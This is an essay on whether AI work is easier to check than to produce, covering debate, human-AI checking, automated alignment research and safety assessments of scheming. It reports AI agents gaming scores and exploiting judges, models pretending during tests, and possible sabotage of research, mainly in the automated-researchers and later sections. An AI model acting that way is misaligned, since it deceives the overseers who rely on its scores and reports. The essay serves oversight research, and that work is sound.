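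The main drawback of good checks, which follows from verifier's law, is that developers can also use them to make AI more capable. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on competition-style maths problems, using a weaker Gemini model to judge its solutions and assign rewards. The rewards kept rising, but the share of right answers peaked and then fell as the model learned to exploit the judge's mistakes. When the researchers also trained the model as a critic, rewarding it for persuading the judge to reject solutions, the judge stayed accurate for much longer. The model's peak accuracy rose from 72.6% to 74.7%, compared with 77.3% for training with an answer key, so the critic provided about 45% of the key's benefit.

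In early runs, the critic also learned to exploit the judge by writing longer and longer criticisms, and it won almost every time until the researchers limited how much it could write. With that limit, the method made supervision more reliable and the supervised model better at maths.

### Can AI research feed on itself?

The downside of good checks would be largest if AI research itself were easy to check. Greenblatt argued that it is "pretty verifiable" in an August 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel (Dwarkesh Podcast, *Human level AIs might build runaway superintelligences by 2032*). A company can give a model a few chips and ask it to train a small AI to a given standard as fast as possible. A program can score the result, and even a half-successful attempt shows measurable progress, unlike most attempts at a proof. Improvements also tend to add up. Greenblatt expects skills learned on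 thousands of small tasks like this to carry over to full-scale research.

If they do, AIs that do research could build AIs that do it better. Greenblatt's median guess is that once AI matches the top human experts, this would produce four or five years' worth of progress in one year. Greenblatt expects full automation of AI research around 2030 or 2031.

Patel objected that some of the most valuable advances were new ways of thinking about a problem, which take much longer to test than a change that makes training faster. Greenblatt replied that the big ideas in machine learning are simple compared with those in mathematics, and that progress depends more on good intuition about details. Greenblatt considered decisions about very large experiments the hardest part to check, because a company gets only a few tries.

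The argument depends on how well skills transfer from small experiments to large ones. Greenblatt expects the transfer to be good but "not amazing". Even partial transfer would shorten the period in which AI could check research but not do it. Supervisors should therefore use that period to audit the systems they already have, and keep at least one strong check out of training so that no model has been trained to pass it.

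### Why human level is the wrong threshold

A checker that matches human experts can still become less useful as the generator improves. Suppose an AI produces 1,000 outputs, of which 200 are wrong, and its checker catches 90% of the errors, so 20 reach users. A newer AI makes only 50 errors in 1,000 outputs, but they are subtler, and the checker catches half of them. Users now receive 25 undetected errors, more than before, even though the newer AI makes a quarter as many errors overall.

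Human experts might also have caught 90% of the old errors and 50% of the new ones. If so, the checker was at human level both times, and comparing it with people would show no change even though the protection got worse.

For N outputs, an error rate e and a share c of errors caught, the number of undetected errors is

N × e × (1 − c).

To keep the number of undetected errors at 20, the checker would have to catch 60% of the newer AI's errors. If the newer AI also produced ten times as much work, it would make 500 errors, and the checker would have to catch 96%. The undetected errors may also do more harm, since people tend to give more capable systems more important work.

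The fall from 90% to 50% is a hypothetical example, but Zhou and colleagues measured a larger fall when the same checker went from checking a weak generator's work to checking a strong one's. Elasky and colleagues cite tests of four oversight games, including debate, in which supervisors succeeded less often as the system they oversaw grew stronger. Supervisors should therefore retest a checker on each new generator's work and set a limit on undetected errors, regardless of how well human experts score.

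### If doing comes first

If AI learns to do the work before it learns to check it, people would receive large amounts of work that no AI could reliably judge. They could still rely on checks that need little judgment, such as running a program or a proof checker, and restrict AI to work whose effects are easy to undo. They would have to judge everything else themselves, perhaps with help from AI that checks unreliably.

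Such help often disappoints. *READY or Not* (2026) cites a meta-analysis of 106 studies in which people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two did alone. *Confirmation bias* (2025) examines one difficulty, that of helping people judge the output of an AI they know is usually right.

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had people and an AI check 1,918 sentences written by Gemini. The AI was right 87.7% of the time and individual people 75.1%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, it was right only 60.5% of the time, while a majority vote of several people was right 71.3%. Using the majority vote for those sentences and the AI for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

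Accuracy reached 91.3% when the people also saw search results and quotations the AI had found. Showing them the AI's verdict, reasoning and confidence made them rely too much on the AI. As people got better at the task with practice, the evidence stopped helping, and the more leading kinds of help made them less accurate.

The method worked much less well on a wider range of tasks. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) used 1,886 questions on knowledge, fact-checking, reading long texts and detecting deception. GPT-5-mini alone was 68.9% accurate, and dividing the questions between it and people raised accuracy to only 69.3%. People were right and the AI wrong on 8.9% of questions, so even a perfect division would have reached only about 78%. The AI's confidence also poorly predicted which questions those were.

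Xu and colleagues then showed people the AI's two most likely answers to the questions it was least sure about. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the AI's 37.7%. Most of the gain came from people adopting the AI's right answers. On questions the AI got wrong, where a supervisor is most needed, the improvement was small enough to be due to chance. Breaking questions into smaller parts helped with long texts and fact-checking but not with detecting deception.

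AI help can work well when the requirements are specific. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people checked whether court cases met a list of requirements, such as having the debtor's correct address. People working with an AI assistant were generally more accurate than people or the assistant alone, and they caught most of the assistant's mistakes. But a clearer display may not be enough to improve people's decisions. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested an interface that listed a task's requirements and the AI agent's assumptions. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but their final decisions were not meaningfully more accurate. Help that raises confidence without improving accuracy could be worse than no help if it leads people to approve work more readily.

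Debate between two AIs gives people a reason to doubt each of them. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran experiments with 507 people, using statements about little-known scientific and technological developments. One group chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Accuracy did not improve in another group, which heard from a single AI adviser that argued for the right statement in some sessions and the wrong one in others.

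However, guessing would have scored 50%. The debate group started below that and ended only a little above it, about nine points ahead of the group with one adviser. With roughly 100 people per experiment, that gap could be due to chance. Combining several people's judgments in a weighted vote looked more promising, with accuracy rising from 45.8% to 65.3%. Among AI judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that fall could be due to chance.

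When supervisors can't judge an output, they may still be able to judge the process that produced it, much as patients choose a surgeon by training and record. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith draws this distinction in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* and expects supervisors to judge both outputs and the process behind them. To judge the process, they could test an AI on tasks they can check, study how its behavior changes from one kind of task to another, and look inside the model for signs of why it behaves as it does.

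A surgeon's earlier patients were real, but an AI may recognize a test and behave better than usual. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, a post adapted from an internal Anthropic document, argues that more capable models will get better at pretending during tests, but not necessarily at keeping the pretense out of their thoughts. That is a reason to invest in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Until its methods are reliable, supervisors in this situation should accept less work than AI can produce.

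### If the order differs by task

Supervisors could hand AI both the work and its checking where good checks exist, and spend their own time on everything else. But AI would then improve fastest at whatever is easiest to score. It might speed up building more powerful models much more than finding out whether they are safe. People might also trust it on hard-to-check tasks because of its excellent record on easy-to-check ones.

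Alignment research contains both kinds of task, and several AI researchers want AI to do most of it. In 2023 OpenAI started a team, led by Leike and Ilya Sutskever, with a four-year plan to build a trustworthy AI alignment researcher of about human level and use it to solve the rest of the problem (AXRP, *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, 2023). Leike's belief that research is easier to evaluate than to produce is central to the plan, because people would have to evaluate the AI researcher's early work.

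Carlsmith supports the plan partly because its first step, building a safe AI researcher of expert level, can't be harder than the whole problem. If people could work out on their own how to build a safe superintelligence, they could also build that researcher. They might be able to build only the researcher, but many fast AI researchers could then help with the rest.

How well people can check this research depends on its type. Carlsmith uses "number-go-up" for tasks judged mainly by whether a score improved, which include much of the research that makes AI more capable. Empirical alignment research is more like ordinary science, where researchers test predictions, argue about what the results mean, and have a fairly good record of settling those arguments. Conceptual research, such as working out which future dangers matter, has no experiments or proofs to settle it, and people's record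 there is much worse. Carlsmith would automate the empirical work first, then have AI run a huge number of experiments on ways to supervise the conceptual work.

### Anthropic's automated researchers

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) describes a test on one empirical problem. A weak model teaches a strong one by labelling examples, many of them wrongly, and the researcher looks for a training method that lets the strong model outperform the weak one. The weak model stands in for people, and the strong model for a future AI smarter than they are.

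The score is the share of the performance gap that the student recovers:

(student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher),

where the ceiling is the student's performance after training on correct labels. If the teacher were right 60% of the time and the ceiling were 80%, a score of 0.23 would mean a student that was right 64.6% of the time, and 0.97 would mean 79.4%.

Two human researchers spent seven days improving four existing methods and reached a score of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days, sharing their findings, and reached 0.97. Their 800 hours of work cost about $18,000. Their best method also scored 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on code, two areas they hadn't worked on. But it produced no significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with the company's normal training system.

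The agents also tried to game the score. On maths tasks, one noticed that the most common answer was usually right, so it told the student to choose that answer and ignored the teacher. On code tasks, an agent ran the programs to see which worked. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, describe a subtler trick. An agent changed its answer to one test question and resubmitted everything. If the score rose, the new answer was right. The researchers caught and disqualified these entries, but had not predicted the tricks.

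Anthropic chose the problem because it has one objective score, which most alignment problems lack. For this kind of problem, the experiment supports Leike's view, because Wen and colleagues spent far less time understanding and verifying the agents' ideas than they would have needed to come up with them. They expect this to change if developers keep rewarding only results, because the ideas may become too strange for people to follow. They also think the bottleneck in alignment research is moving from proposing and testing ideas to designing good evaluations.

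An August follow-up, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner), used more than one measure. In it, Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to reduce ten kinds of bad behavior in small models, including deception and flattery. Its methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap to a perfect score on public tests and also worked on a test Claude never saw. They beat the best ideas from 28 experienced researchers on all seven problems the researchers tackled. But the researchers had at most eight hours and couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while Claude's figure was the best of about 150 attempts.

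Anthropic reports that an AI monitor found attempted cheating in 39 of about 1,600 records of the agents' work. The monitor and the agents were all Claude Opus 4.8, so the monitor may have shared the agents' blind spots. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because this model still tends to reveal such attempts in its written reasoning.

Chen and colleagues consider this kind of research comparatively safe to automate because a method's success is measured by a benchmark rather than judged by a fallible person. But someone still has to decide whether the benchmark measures the danger that matters, because a model can score well on every public test of deception and still deceive people in a situation no test covers.

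### Sound papers, wrong conclusion

Bowkis and colleagues argue that automated alignment research could mislead its supervisors even if no AI tried to sabotage it. The research is meant to produce an overall safety assessment, an estimate of how likely the next model is to be "scheming", or pursuing a hidden goal. Developers have to combine indirect evidence, such as tests of honesty and studies of the model's internals, and judge how much it proves, because a direct test would mean putting the model in a position to do serious harm.

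Such an assessment could reach the wrong conclusion even if every paper behind it were sound. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence against scheming but all assume the same theory of how models come to behave as they do. If that theory is wrong, the evidence from all ten could fail at once.

Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose the developers initially see a 50% chance that the model is scheming, and each paper's method always clears an honest model but wrongly clears a scheming one 30% of the time. If the methods' mistakes were independent, all ten would clear a scheming model only about six times in a million (0.3¹⁰), so ten good results would leave almost no doubt that the model is honest. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is false, in which case all ten methods miss the scheming. After the same ten results, the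 chance that the model is scheming is about 9%, but a developer who treated the papers as independent would confidently release it.

Human researchers make this mistake too. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted that light travelled through an "aether", and later experiments and theory corrected them. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that alignment researchers can count on being corrected in the same way, because they might not discover their error until a dangerous model has been released.

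AI could make the problem worse. Copies of one model share training and habits of thought, so their errors are likely to be more alike than those of separate human teams. Adding AI reviewers would help less than adding independent ones, since they often repeat one another. AI could also produce far more papers, with more hidden connections between them. Supervisors could read less by asking AI to pick out the few that matter, but they would then depend on its choice.

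Debate doesn't yet solve this, because most protocols assume that judgments on the parts of a claim are simple to combine. The parts of a safety assessment are probabilities that depend on one another, which makes them harder to combine.

Bowkis and colleagues show how a convincing assessment could be wrong, but they don't show how often that would happen. Their argument is still a strong reason to reject a safety assessment that merely counts favorable results. Supervisors should ask which assumptions the results share and look for evidence that would hold even if those assumptions were false. Carlsmith adds that the standard must be higher if the AIs doing the research might be scheming, because they could withhold their best work or deliberately make errors that people won't notice.

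### Improving AI on hard-to-check work first

If AI will otherwise improve fastest where checking is easiest, developers could deliberately work on its judgment in areas that are harder to check. People disagree about whether they need to. In the interview with Patel, Greenblatt said that AI had improved a great deal even at tasks that are hard to verify, such as essay writing. Bowkis and colleagues don't accept writing as evidence because people can judge essays fairly well, which lets developers train on human opinions of them. That approach wouldn't work for a task on which human opinions are systematically wrong.

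Experiments could help settle this. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using research that finished after a model's training data ended, so researchers know the outcome but the model doesn't. They could train the model on easily checked tasks, then ask it to judge what the early evidence actually showed. Another proposal is to give non-experts questions that only experts can answer and see whether an oversight method brings their answers closer to the experts'. For correlated evidence, researchers could test whether models can forecast sets of events that depend on one another. One team could also hide errors in a large collection of papers while another team looks for them with AI help.

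Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* recommends starting now on work that AI can't speed up, such as building records that take years to accumulate. A research group could record its internal discussions so that future models could learn how experts choose between ideas and abandon bad ones. Someone could also collect many human judgments about what wise decisions look like.

Forethought considers conceptual research the most worrying case. People are poor at telling whether an explanation has clarified a problem or only feels satisfying, so training on their approval could make an AI more persuasive instead of more accurate. An AI judge used in their place would also need to be checked, and small errors could grow from one generation of models to the next. Forethought suggests looking for training methods that researchers have some independent reason to expect will lead toward the truth,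 perhaps with models that learn by competing against themselves, but it does not claim to know what such a method would look like.
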